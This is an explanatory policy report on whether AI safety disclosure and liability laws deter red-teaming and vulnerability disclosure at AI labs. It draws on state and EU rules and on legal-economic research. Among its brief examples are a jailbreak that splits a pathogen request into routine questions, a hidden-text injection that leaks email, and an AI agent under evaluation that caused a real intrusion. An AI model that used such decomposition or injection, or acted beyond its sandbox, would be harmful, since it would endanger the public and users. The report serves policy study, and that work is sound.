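# Whether mandatory safety disclosure and pre-release certification slow red-teaming and vulnerability disclosure in AI labs

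## What red-teaming, disclosure and certification are, and what the law requires

Red-teaming an AI system means deliberately attacking or provoking it to find harmful behaviour or security holes. AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, do this before they release a model and usually continue afterwards, using their own staff, outside specialists and other AI systems. When they release a model, many also publish a system card, a report that describes the tests and their results.

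For years labs did all this voluntarily. The European Union placed legal duties on developers of general-purpose models in August 2025, California followed in January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. These laws require the largest developers to publish how they handle severe risks and to report serious incidents. Some proposals would also keep a model off the market until a regulator approved it. Critics argue that developers who must publish what they find, and may be sued over it, have a reason to look less hard or keep quiet. Supporters expect the opposite, because a company has to run tests before it can publish the results.

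### How a flaw comes to light

A flaw is any property of a model, or of the software around it, that lets it cause harm or lets people misuse it. Legal duties depend on who finds the flaw, whose product contains it and whether it has already hurt anyone.

Suppose a lab's red team tests a new model a month before release. The model refuses when the testers ask directly how to grow a dangerous pathogen, but it answers every question when they split the request into twenty routine laboratory questions. No one has been harmed, and only the lab knows about the problem. It can retrain the model, add a filter, postpone the release or release the model as planned.

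Later, when the model is on sale, an independent researcher notices that hidden text on a web page can make it forward a user's private email to a stranger. This flaw is a vulnerability because an attacker could exploit it. The researcher reports it to the lab and agrees to wait 90 days before publishing so the lab can fix it. This is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells whoever can fix the vulnerability and publishes after an agreed time. The researcher has to trust the lab to fix the flaw and not take legal action.

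A lab's model can also find vulnerabilities in other people's software. Suppose the lab has it examine a free code library that thousands of programs use to open image files, and it discovers that a malformed image can let an attacker take over the computer that opens it. The only people who can fix the library may be a handful of volunteers who have never dealt with the lab. The lab is then in the same position as an independent researcher who has found a flaw in someone else's product. *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), counts this among the risks that have gone from hypothetical to documented, because models have found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities.

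An incident is an event in which a flaw caused harm or came close to it. A test can itself cause an incident. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated an intrusion and traced it to an AI agent that OpenAI was evaluating at the time, according to *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) by disclose.io, an advocacy group for security researchers.

### Publishing, reporting, auditing and certifying

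The words "regulation" and "transparency" cover four separate legal duties on AI labs, which could affect testing in quite different ways. Public debate often treats these duties as one.

A safety framework is a developer's published document on how it assesses and limits severe risks. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), or SB 53, requires a large developer to publish such a framework, follow it, review it every year, and post any material change within 30 days, with its reasons. By the time it releases a new or substantially modified model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information is enough.

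SB 53 does not list tests that a developer must run. The developer chooses its own tests and danger thresholds, and must then follow them. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues explain that because companies hold much of the relevant expertise, the law relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and it gives government bodies the power to check their claims.

These laws define "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. The red team's pathogen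 questions are directly relevant to this definition. The email leak almost certainly falls outside it, and SB 53 does not require anyone to publish the leak.

Incident reporting begins after something has gone wrong. The developer tells a government office within days or hours, and the public may see only an anonymised yearly summary. The state definitions of a reportable event mostly require death or bodily injury, so an ordinary red-team finding triggers no report. The state laws also do not require a lab to report a vulnerability that its model discovers in someone else's software.

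An audit is an outside check of whether a developer follows its framework and the law. It need not come before release, so a lab can keep releasing models while the auditor works. Illinois is the only state to have enacted an audit requirement, which starts in 2028, though a federal discussion draft would extend audits to the whole country (DLA Piper, 2026, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

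Under pre-release certification, a developer may not release a model until a regulator or an authorized body has approved it. New medicines and airliner designs need similar approval before they reach the market. As of December 2026, no US law requires pre-release certification for AI models. According to DLA Piper, the three state transparency laws focus on disclosure and reporting and place no substantive limits on developing or deploying models.

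Some existing rules resemble certification but do not require a regulator to approve the model. New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This is a registration that lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, and it involves no assessment of the model. In the EU, companies that have signed the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must send the regulator a safety report before they put a model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. They do not have to wait for the regulator's approval.

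### The rules in force or enacted as of December 2026

The four state laws share most of their definitions. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final wording of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, uses the same figures as California. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) still gives older figures for New York, a threshold of 100 casualties and $100 million in computing costs, neither of which appears in the final wording.

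In the EU, the heavier duties fall on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which means models with high-impact capabilities. According to the law firm Steptoe, these providers must notify the AI Office (the European Commission's regulator for these models), evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. It is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs it.

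| Law | Who it covers | What developers owe | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 training operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Safety framework, transparency report, incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use, whistleblower protection | Transparency report by release; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
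| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds | Same documents and reports, plus a disclosure statement; no whistleblower protection | Transparency report by release; incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent risk | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | Everything in the California row, plus a disclosure statement and a yearly independent audit | As in New York; audit report public within 30 days of receipt | As in New York | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
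| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Same thresholds, for developers doing business in the state | Whistleblower protection only, with an anonymous internal reporting channel at large developers | Channel in place by 1 January 2027 | $1,000 per violation | 1 October 2026 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports; Code signatories also send a safety report on each model | Safety report before release; first incident report within 2 to 15 days by severity, updates every 4 weeks, final report within 60 days of resolution | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

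Connecticut does not require a published safety framework, although disclose.io lists it among the states that do. The relevant part of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk but does not require anyone to publish anything. Davis Polk (2026) reads it the same way in *Connecticut's AI legislation*. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out a model that evades human control.

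The EU deadlines for reporting incidents come from the Code, as summarised by the Future of Life Institute (2025). The strictest, two days, applies when a model has caused serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure. The duties for general-purpose AI models started in August 2025, with special rules for models already on the market (European Commission, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, 2024), but the Commission's power to investigate and fine began a year later (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

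The EU can fine a company with €10 billion in turnover up to €300 million. The maximum in New York and Illinois is $3 million for a repeat violation, and in California it is $1 million for any violation. For the smallest company that can incur California's fine, $1 million is about 0.2% of yearly revenue. The total could be higher, because the California limit applies to each violation and SB 53 doesn't say how to count them. Still, a state fine alone looks too small to make a large lab give up testing. If critics are right that the laws discourage testing in the United States, most of the deterrent must come from something other than fines, most likely lawsuits.

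Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but in California, New York and Illinois the civil penalties for these breaches apply only to large developers. A company with a very large model and $400 million in revenue, for example, has these duties but does not face the penalties. Davis Polk (2026) notes this gap in the New York law for misleading statements.

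The state laws may not last in their present form. California's Department of Technology must reassess the definitions in SB 53 each year, so coverage may change (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would bar states from adopting or enforcing new substantive obligations on AI developers in the subjects it covers.

### How liability reaches a developer

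A developer can face consequences for a flaw, or for what it wrote about one, in several ways, and regulators' fines are the most visible. In California, New York and Illinois, the attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false or misleading statement, or breaks its own framework. Because the developer writes the framework itself, liability for breaking it makes a vague promise safer than a precise one.

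Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose AI models that intentionally or negligently break the rules, give it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or refuse it access to a model. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm act legal leaves open whether that will hold in practice.

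New York and Illinois expressly deny injured people a right to sue over a breach of these Acts, and only California's attorney general can seek that state's civil penalty. But all three laws leave existing rights and remedies untouched, so someone harmed by a model can still bring an ordinary claim for damages. Their lawyers can use pre-trial discovery, in which each side can demand the other's internal documents, to obtain the red team's notes.

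In the pathogen example, if the lab added a weak filter and released the model, and someone then used the model to make people ill, the victims might sue for negligence or product liability. In a negligence suit, they must show that the lab failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their injury. The red team's memo is good evidence that the lab could foresee the danger. In a product-liability suit, they argue that the model was defective, either in its design or because it lacked a warning, and in some versions of the claim they need not prove carelessness. Whether a model counts as a "product" is still in dispute.

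Punitive damages are meant to punish, and they come on top of compensation. American states typically reserve them for malice, fraud or a conscious disregard for other people's safety. A message showing that a manager read the memo and ordered the release anyway could be evidence of that disregard.

False-statement claims concern what the lab said more than the model itself. If the lab wrote in its system card that the model reliably refuses to help with pathogens, the attorney general could sue over a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Customers might also bring claims under consumer-protection law, and investors under securities law. The three state transparency laws excuse a developer's statement if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. A lab that had the red team's memo on file would find that defence hard to use.

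### Four things that "slowing" could mean

Testing whether legal duties slow red-teaming and disclosure requires specifying what changes. There are four possible changes, and each needs its own evidence.

Mandatory disclosure and certification could slow red-teaming by leading labs to run fewer or narrower tests and to avoid questions whose answers they would have to publish. If this happens, red-teaming budgets and staff hours should fall, and each model should have fewer outside evaluators. Transparency reports should provide some of this evidence, since large developers must state the extent of third-party involvement. The number of flaws a lab finds is a poorer measure, because a drop can mean either less searching or a better model.

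A lab might instead test as much as before but write less down. Staff then share findings by word of mouth or through lawyers, because legal privilege keeps communications with lawyers out of pre-trial discovery. Outsiders seldom see this happen, though traces of it turn up in court files, former employees' accounts, and industries with longer histories of litigation. Engineers who join the lab later also cannot learn from findings that nobody recorded.

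Reduced disclosure is the easiest kind of slowdown to observe. Labs still run and record the tests, but they publish shorter system cards, redact more, write vaguer incident reports, or tell the maintainers of a faulty code library about the fault late. Reduced disclosure also includes labs using legal threats to stop outside researchers from publishing. The laws can both increase and reduce disclosure. They compel some of it, and where they protect whistleblowers, an employee who works on catastrophic risk can take a suppressed finding to the authorities. But they also give a company's lawyers more reason to review every sentence of a system card.

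Later release means a longer gap between the end of training and the public launch. Supporters of certification would count some delay as a benefit if the lab used the time for testing. If the same staff used it for paperwork, the model would come out later with no more testing. Release dates don't show which happened, so a study of delay also has to measure what labs did during the gap.

Any of the four could move in the opposite direction, and a single law could raise one while lowering another. For example, a duty to publish results might lead labs to tell the public more but make them less willing to look for problems. These effects will be hard to separate from other changes in AI, because the law leaves few large American labs unaffected to compare against. SB 53 sets no minimum level of business in California, and anyone anywhere can read the documents it requires. Official data will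 also be slow to arrive. California's first anonymised summary of incidents is due in January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's by January 2029. All three will cover only incidents, the small share of flaws that caused serious harm.

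## Why knowing about a flaw can cost a developer more than not knowing

Official figures on AI incidents will take years to accumulate, so for now the claim that legal duties discourage testing rests mostly on an argument about incentives. Before a red-team test, nobody at the lab knows whether the model will help someone grow a pathogen. Afterwards, the lab may hold a dated memo showing that it will. If the lab can fix the flaw cheaply, it does so, and the memo does little damage. But the lab may have no good fix and release the model anyway. If someone then uses the model to make people ill, judges and juries will usually treat a lab that knew of the danger more harshly than one that did not. A lab that never ran the test may therefore owe less for the same harm, which gives executives who foresee this a reason to skip the test.

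A reporting duty makes knowing about a flaw more costly, because a published finding can put off customers and investors even if the flaw never hurts anyone. Publication can also help people sue. According to *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), part of a report by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, people harmed by AI often cannot prove or even recognise that an AI system was responsible, but disclosures and audits can help them see the connection.

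The argument holds only if a lab that knew about a flaw must pay more for the same harm than a lab that did not, and only if the lab cannot remove the flaw cheaply after finding it. Whether knowledge increases what a lab must pay depends on which liability rule a court applies.

### How liability rules treat what a lab knew

Under strict liability, whoever causes an accident pays for all the losses, however careful they were. Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) illustrates this with an accident that causes losses of 100. Without precautions, the accident happens 15% of the time, for an expected loss of 15. Moderate precautions cost 3 and cut the chance to 10%, for a total of 13. High precautions cost 6 and cut the chance to 8%, for a total of 14. Someone who must pay every loss therefore chooses moderate precautions, which also cost society the least overall. Because liability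 doesn't depend on what the person knew, a lab would owe the same for the pathogen deaths with or without the memo. Testing could still help the lab by showing which precautions were worth buying.

If a court applied negligence to Shavell's figures and treated moderate care as reasonable, an injurer could spend 3 and owe nothing, or spend nothing and expect to pay 15, so it would spend the 3. The two rules therefore produce the same precautions when everyone knows the odds. They can differ when nobody knows the odds until someone pays for a test, because a court then has to decide whose knowledge sets the standard. Ignorance lowers the standard if the court judges the lab by what it knew, but not if the court judges it by what a sensible lab would have found out.

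American courts often hold manufacturers responsible for dangers they should have known about. In Borel v. Fibreboard, a 1973 asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and required them to test their products. But victims of an untested product still have to prove what a proper test would have found, which is harder than producing a memo that shows the company knew of the danger. A lab that tested can therefore be easier to sue successfully than one that didn't, even where the law holds both to the same standard.

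Punitive damages depend on the defendant's state of mind. A lab can hardly have consciously disregarded a danger it never learned about, unless it avoided learning on purpose. In Global-Tech v. SEB, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court treated a company as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. By that reasoning, a lab would be exposed to punitive damages if it cancelled a test because its scientists expected a bad result, but not if it never thought of the test.

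| Rule | What victims must show | Effect of a red-team memo | Effect of never having tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The lab's activity, or a defect in its product, caused the harm | No change in what the lab owes | No change in what the lab owes |
| Negligence, judged by what the lab actually knew | The lab took too little care for the danger it knew about | Raises the standard of care | Lowers the standard of care |
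| Negligence, judged by what a reasonable lab would have known | The lab took too little care for a danger it should have known about | Makes the case easier to prove | No excuse, but victims must show what a test would have found |
| Punitive damages | In most states, malice, fraud or conscious disregard of the danger | Often the central evidence | A strong defence, unless the lab avoided learning on purpose |

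An AI lab in the United States mostly faces liability rules under which its knowledge of a flaw matters. Negligence applies by default, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024). Courts impose strict liability on "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, but they hesitate to add to the list. Product liability is partly strict in many states, but courts have more often decided that software is not a product unless it is part of a physical one.

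Knowledge also matters when a criminal misuses the model, because courts tend to excuse a company that could not have foreseen the misuse. Ignorance of the flaw would give the lab limited protection. As van der Merwe and colleagues point out, many experts have publicly warned about serious misuse, and many of the companies acknowledge the possibility. A lab that has published a safety framework on pathogen risk cannot easily argue that it did not foresee that risk. The memo would also show that the lab knew this model had this flaw.

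Europe is moving towards strict liability. The EU abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025, but its new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. People who suffer injury or property damage will not have to prove carelessness. A producer can still defend itself by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a member state has removed that defence. This defence depends on what anyone could have known, so a lab gains nothing by staying ignorant of a defect that a standard test would have shown.

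### What economists have found

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, analysed a firm that does not know whether its activity is dangerous and can pay a fixed sum to find out, for example through extra laboratory tests. As Goeschl and Pfrommer (2015) summarise his results in *Learning by Negligence*, strict liability leads the firm to test and take care to the right extent, because the firm bears every cost. Negligence does equally well if the court either holds the firm liable for failing to test when it should have, or expects the level of care that sensible testing would have shown was needed.

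Negligence law fails to encourage firms to look for dangers if courts set the standard of care by what the firm actually knew. A firm that learns of a serious danger has to spend more on precautions. If it hadn't known, it wouldn't have been liable, and the victims would have borne the cost of the accidents those precautions prevent. Most of the benefit of the firm's spending therefore goes to other people. This is the critics' argument, and it applies to this version of negligence.

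Negligence liability can also lead firms to test too much. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, describe a result by Louis Kaplow and Shavell, also from 1992. A firm that meets the standard of care owes nothing for accidents that still happen. Learning what the standard requires is therefore worth more to the firm than to society, and the firm may spend too much to find out.

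Bajtelsmit and Thistle found that when liability insurance is available, a firm may prefer not to know about a danger even if the information is free. An uninformed firm can insure at an average price, while an informed one may discover that it is the dangerous kind and has higher costs. This probably matters less for a big lab than for a small firm, since the result depends on the firm being averse to risk. California, New York and Illinois also generally bar companies from insuring against punitive damages for their own misconduct, so the lab itself must pay the damages that depend most on what it knew.

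In Shavell's 1992 model, a firm can find out in the laboratory whether its product is dangerous before anyone gets hurt. That does not fit AI labs, whose users keep finding flaws that the labs' own tests missed. Goeschl and Pfrommer studied technologies of this kind, where people learn about the danger only by using the product widely. Strict liability can then keep a product off the market even when society would have learned a lot from its use, and they found that a well-designed negligence rule sometimes does better. Strict liability removes the penalty on knowledge, but it may also reduce what everyone learns after release.

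*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) examines a duty to publish, which none of these results concerns. In the paper's model, each firm sells a different product, and at first neither the firm nor its customers know how much harm the product does. The firm can pay to find out. Customers buy if the product is worth more to them than its price plus the harm they expect from it. In the simplest version, nobody can sue.

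When disclosure is voluntary, a firm publishes good news and withholds bad news. Customers distrust silence, but they cannot tell a firm that is hiding something from one that never tested, so silence does the firm only limited harm. Mandatory disclosure forces the firm to publish bad news too, which makes testing less valuable to the firm, so fewer firms pay for it.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose customers' valuations of a product are spread evenly from 0 to 10, production costs nothing, and the harm per unit is either 2 or 6 with equal probability. If customers expect a harm of *h*, the firm's maximum profit is (10 − *h*)²/4, which is 16 when they expect 2, 9 when they expect 4, and 4 when they expect 6.

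- **Mandatory disclosure:** a firm that tests earns 16 or 4, an average of 10. A firm that does not test earns 9, because customers expect the average harm of 4. The test is worth 1.
- **Voluntary disclosure:** if half the firms test, customers expect a harm of about 4.7 from a silent firm, which then earns 7.1. A firm that tests earns 16 after good news and 7.1 after bad news, an average of 11.6. The test is worth about 4.4.

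Polinsky and Shavell found that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure leads to fewer tests, but it lets customers see the bad news that firms would otherwise hide. Adding negligence liability to their model changes nothing important, because firms take the required care and so never pay damages. Under strict liability, it makes no difference whether disclosure is mandatory, because customers who know they will be compensated for any harm buy the same products whatever they learn about the danger.

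The model assumes that firms, rather than the state, decide how much to test. This fits American AI labs reasonably well, much as SB 53 lets developers choose their own tests. Polinsky and Shavell note that a government able to regulate testing perfectly could require disclosure without reducing testing, but that real rules are much cruder. For example, a US rule requires bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one.

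Two other assumptions of the economic model fit AI labs badly. The first is that the people harmed are customers. This is roughly true when a user's email leaks, but a pathogen made with an AI system's help would mostly kill people who had never bought anything from the lab, and customers may not pay much less for a system because it endangers strangers. The second is that the state at least sometimes finds out whether a firm knows about a danger. Regulators can issue subpoenas and whistleblowers can help, but a lab that keeps its findings out of writing is hard to catch.

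The largest difference between Polinsky and Shavell's model and AI labs is that firms in the model cannot use what they learn to make the product safer. AI labs red-team largely to retrain their systems or add safeguards, so they have a reason to test even when they must publish the results. The model also has no courts that punish a firm for having known about a risk. The paper therefore supports the claim that a duty to publish can discourage testing by hurting sales, but it provides no evidence about the fear of lawsuits.

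### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real lab. A model has a 20% chance of having a serious flaw. A red-team test costs $0.1m and detects the flaw half the time if it exists, so the test has a 10% chance of finding one. A flaw that the lab leaves unfixed has a 10% chance of causing $100m of harm, an expected harm of $10m. If the lab did not know about the flaw, it pays 30% of the harm on average, because victims may fail to trace the harm to the model or may lose in court. If it knew, it pays 90%. The expected cost of an unfixed flaw is therefore $3m if the lab did not know about it and $9m if it did.

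Flaws that the test would miss cost the lab the same whether it tests or not, so the table leaves them out.

| What the lab does | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does not test | 0.1 × $3m | $0.3m |
| Tests, and a fix costs $1m | $0.1m + 0.1 × $1m | $0.2m |
| Tests, no fix exists, and it releases anyway | $0.1m + 0.1 × $9m | $1.0m |
| Tests and fixes, and each finding brings $2.5m of bad publicity | $0.1m + 0.1 × ($1m + $2.5m) | $0.45m |
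| Tests, no fix exists, but legal protection keeps its share at 30% | $0.1m + 0.1 × $3m | $0.4m |

With these figures, a lab that expects a fix to cost less than $2m will test out of self-interest, even if no law requires it. The penalty for knowing about a flaw changes the decision only when the lab might find one it cannot fix cheaply, and it usually cannot tell in advance whether it will. If some flaws have a $1m fix and others have none, the lab will test only if more than 87.5% of the flaws it might find are fixable.

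Bad publicity works differently because it also hurts labs that fix their flaws. If publicity costs the lab more than $1m per finding, the lab will prefer not to test, even though testing and fixing would have cost only $0.2m and prevented $1m of expected harm. A legal duty to publish every finding could therefore discourage the tests that do the most good. A duty to publish summaries, or to publish after the fix, would cost the lab less.

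Legal protection that keeps an informed lab's share at 30% removes the penalty for knowing about a flaw, but the lab still has to pay for the test. If it knows that no fix exists, it will still skip the test, because it faces $0.4m with the test and $0.3m without. Protection helps more when the lab is unsure whether a fix exists. The lab will then test if more than 50% of the flaws it might find are fixable, compared with 87.5% without protection.

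A regulator could instead fine labs that do not test. If no fix exists and the regulator notices every skipped test, the fine needed to make testing worthwhile must exceed $0.7m for a lab without protection and $0.1m for a lab with it. If the regulator notices only one skipped test in five, the fines must exceed $3.5m and $0.5m. At that rate, California's maximum of $1m per violation would be enough for a lab with protection but not for one without. It would apply only if the lab had promised the test in its own framework.

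Protection reduces the amount a lab will spend to fix a flaw it has found. If the flaw does $10m of expected harm, a lab that expects to pay for 90% of the harm will spend up to $9m on a fix, but a lab that expects to pay for 30% will spend only up to $3m. A protected lab might therefore find more flaws and leave more of them unfixed, unless the protection depends on fixing them.

Under strict liability the lab would pay for all the harm in every case. Not testing would cost it $1.0m, testing and fixing $0.2m, and testing without fixing $1.1m. The lab would test whenever it expected a fix to cost less than $9m, which is also the limit below which testing is worthwhile for society. The limit in the original example is only $2m because a lab that doesn't know about a flaw pays so little for the harm. A second way to close the gap may therefore be to make labs pay more for harm from flaws they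 didn't know about.

### Why a lab may test anyway

Courts can make ignorance more expensive by treating a failure to test as negligence. Van der Merwe and colleagues discuss a scenario in which a company releases a powerful model without carefully evaluating how people might misuse it, and a criminal then uses it to build a computer worm. They think it plausible that the company would be liable under existing law. Courts also generally treat a company's failure to follow its industry's safety practices as strong evidence of negligence. Testing for dangerous capabilities was already becoming standard practice by 2024, when van der Merwe and colleagues wrote, and the new state laws make that practice easier to prove because large developers must now publish their assessments. If a lab skips a test that its competitors describe in their transparency reports, victims can cite those reports against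 it.

Developers could still be liable if the whole industry stopped testing. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats lacked one, but the court still found a breach of duty because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without one. In the worked example, the same comparison is between $0.2m for testing and fixing and $1m of expected harm.

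If courts made a lab that skipped the test pay 90% of the harm from every flaw the test would have found, not testing would cost $0.9m. Testing would cost far less than that when a fix exists and only $0.1m more when none does. But victims would have to convince the court that the test would have found the flaw that harmed them, which is hard when the test succeeds only half the time. Van der Merwe and colleagues found little or no case law on developers of general-purpose models, so in 2024 a lab's lawyers could only guess what share a lab that hadn't tested would pay.

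Customers also give labs a reason to test. A bank that plans to give an AI agent access to its accounts wants to know how the agent behaves under attack, and it may buy from a competitor if the lab has no results to show. In the worked example, even when no fix exists, testing pays if it brings in more than $0.7m of extra profit, which one large contract could cover. That is 0.14% of the $500m in yearly revenue at which most of the state duties begin. But customers mainly ask about dangers to themselves, so their demand will do more to uncover email leaks than to uncover models that give help with pathogens, which is the kind of danger the state laws are about.

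Developers also need red-team findings to know what to train against, and some lessons carry over to the next model even if the current one cannot be fixed. To outweigh the legal penalty in the worked example, each unfixable finding would have to be worth $7m to the lab, or $1m with protection. A lab also loses business after an incident whether or not it knew about the flaw. If each incident cost the lab $50m in lost sales, the expected cost of not testing would rise from $0.3m to $0.8m, and testing and fixing would be cheaper even with the $2.5m publicity cost. The $0.7m gap for unfixable flaws would not change, because the lab would suffer the same incidents whether or not it tested.

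Liability gives a lab less reason to test for the very largest harms because, as van der Merwe and colleagues note, a company cannot pay out more than it has. If a disaster would bankrupt the lab anyway, punitive damages add nothing, so knowing about the flaw costs little extra. But the lab also ignores any harm it could never pay for, and therefore undervalues a test that might prevent the disaster.

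Kierans and colleagues go further and argue that thorough records reduce a responsible developer's liability. They rely partly on research on the nuclear industry, in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that well-documented safety management can significantly lower an operator's liability. This is evidence of what those professionals expect, from an industry with detailed rules and inspections. In an AI case, a record showing that the lab found the pathogen flaw, added a filter and checked that the filter worked would be a good defence, but a record that stopped at the finding would help the other side.

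## How lawsuits change what companies write down and investigate

A company that expects a lawsuit can reduce the risk of a damaging record by not investigating, by investigating without writing up the results, or by writing them up and showing them to almost nobody. The best evidence of which option companies choose comes from data breaches, because many companies have had to investigate a breach while preparing for claims from customers whose data was stolen.

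### Breach investigations without a report

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews, held between 2020 and 2022, with lawyers, insurers, regulators and the forensic investigators who work out how attackers got in. One researcher took notes on each video call because early participants did not want to be recorded. The researchers asked all 23 lawyers a consistent set of questions so that they could count the answers. The interviews show how these people work and what reasons they give, but not how common each practice is across all breaches.

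A company that discovers a breach often calls a lawyer first, and the lawyer hires the investigators. CrowdStrike, a security company, reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020. Companies do this partly because legal privilege can then cover the investigators' communications, if those communications help the lawyer give legal advice. A related rule, work-product immunity, covers documents that lawyers and their consultants prepare for a lawsuit they reasonably expect.

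In 2020 a court ruling made lawyers much less confident in this arrangement. The year before, a hacker had stolen the personal data of 100 million Capital One customers. The day after the bank discovered the theft, it hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and the two hired the security company Mandiant to investigate under the firm's direction. Mandiant's report contained a timeline of the attack, an analysis of which defences had failed and a list of repairs. When customers sued, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give them the report. The court noted that the bank already had a contract with Mandiant before the breach and had passed the report to its board and dozens of technical staff. The bank also could not show that Mandiant would have written a different report if no lawsuit had been likely.

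Capital One lost legal protection for the report partly because the investigators already had a relationship with the bank and their findings reached technical staff. Those same facts had made the report useful. After the ruling, many lawyers hired investigators who had never worked for the client, shared the findings with fewer people, and told investigators not to recommend improvements.

Many lawyers also stopped asking for a written report. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write one, and about half said their standard practice was to tell investigators not to. One lawyer estimated that 75% of investigations produced a written report before the Capital One ruling and at most 25% did afterwards. An investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in less than 5% of cases.

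Lawyers were more willing to ask for a written report when attackers had got past good security than when the investigation revealed serious neglect. One lawyer said that some findings are "just so bad that you don't want to reduce that to writing". Companies that neglected security, which have the most to learn, are therefore the least likely to have a written record of what went wrong.

Forensic investigators told Schwarcz and colleagues that replacing written reports with spoken briefings weakens security, because staff who heard the briefing leave and IT managers have no document to support requests for money. Many lawyers said spoken advice was enough, although several disagreed. Both groups have an interest in the answer, since lawyers gain business from controlling investigations and investigators sell follow-up work.

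Even when companies write findings down, their lawyers routinely refuse to give them to insurers, regulators or the police, because showing a privileged document to an outsider can end the privilege. Courts disagree about whether showing one to a regulator ends it.

In some cases, the threat of private lawsuits led companies to write less, while outside demands for documentation led them to write more. Some lawyers said they might ask for a full report if the client faced close regulatory scrutiny, because it could show the regulator that the company had responded properly. Another lawyer said that European data-protection law and American health-privacy law often require companies to document what they found, so the firm wrote a separate report for that purpose. After a breach at the retailer Target, the payment card companies required an independent investigation, which ran alongside the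 one for Target's lawyers.

### Security tests before a breach

Companies investigate breaches after harm has occurred, when a lawsuit is already likely, whereas red-teaming takes place before any harm. The closest equivalent to red-teaming in ordinary computer security is a penetration test, in which a company pays specialists to attack its own systems.

Courts rarely let companies withhold the results of such tests. A company cannot claim that it prepared a test for a lawsuit if nothing has gone wrong yet, and most tests serve business purposes more than legal ones. After a breach in 2015, the health insurer Premera Blue Cross tried to withhold technology audits from 2013 and 2014. The court ruled that the audits were not privileged because they were a normal part of running the business, even though Premera had put lawyers in charge of them.

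Schwarcz and colleagues found only limited evidence that companies avoid testing for fear of creating documents that could be used against them. Such an effect should have appeared here, where companies know that plaintiffs can probably obtain the results. Most people the researchers interviewed thought the deterrent was more theoretical than real, because preventing a breach is worth much more to a company than avoiding an awkward document. One lawyer noted that the document would harm a company only if it suffered an incident whose cause the earlier test had found. A few lawyers, however, believed that some clients tested less.

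Lawyers changed how testers described the results. Several tried to stop testers from marking problems in red or using dramatic warnings, partly because they thought testers exaggerated to win more work. One told a team with terrible findings to leave its report as a draft. An executive who reads a softened report may not realise how urgent the problem is.

These findings are encouraging for AI red-teaming, but they have two weaknesses. First, Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed outside specialists rather than companies' own general counsel, and a company that decided against a test would not have hired those specialists. Second, the legal penalty for knowing about a flaw matters most when no cheap fix exists. A company can usually patch what a penetration test finds, but a lab may have no reliable way to stop a model from answering dangerous questions.

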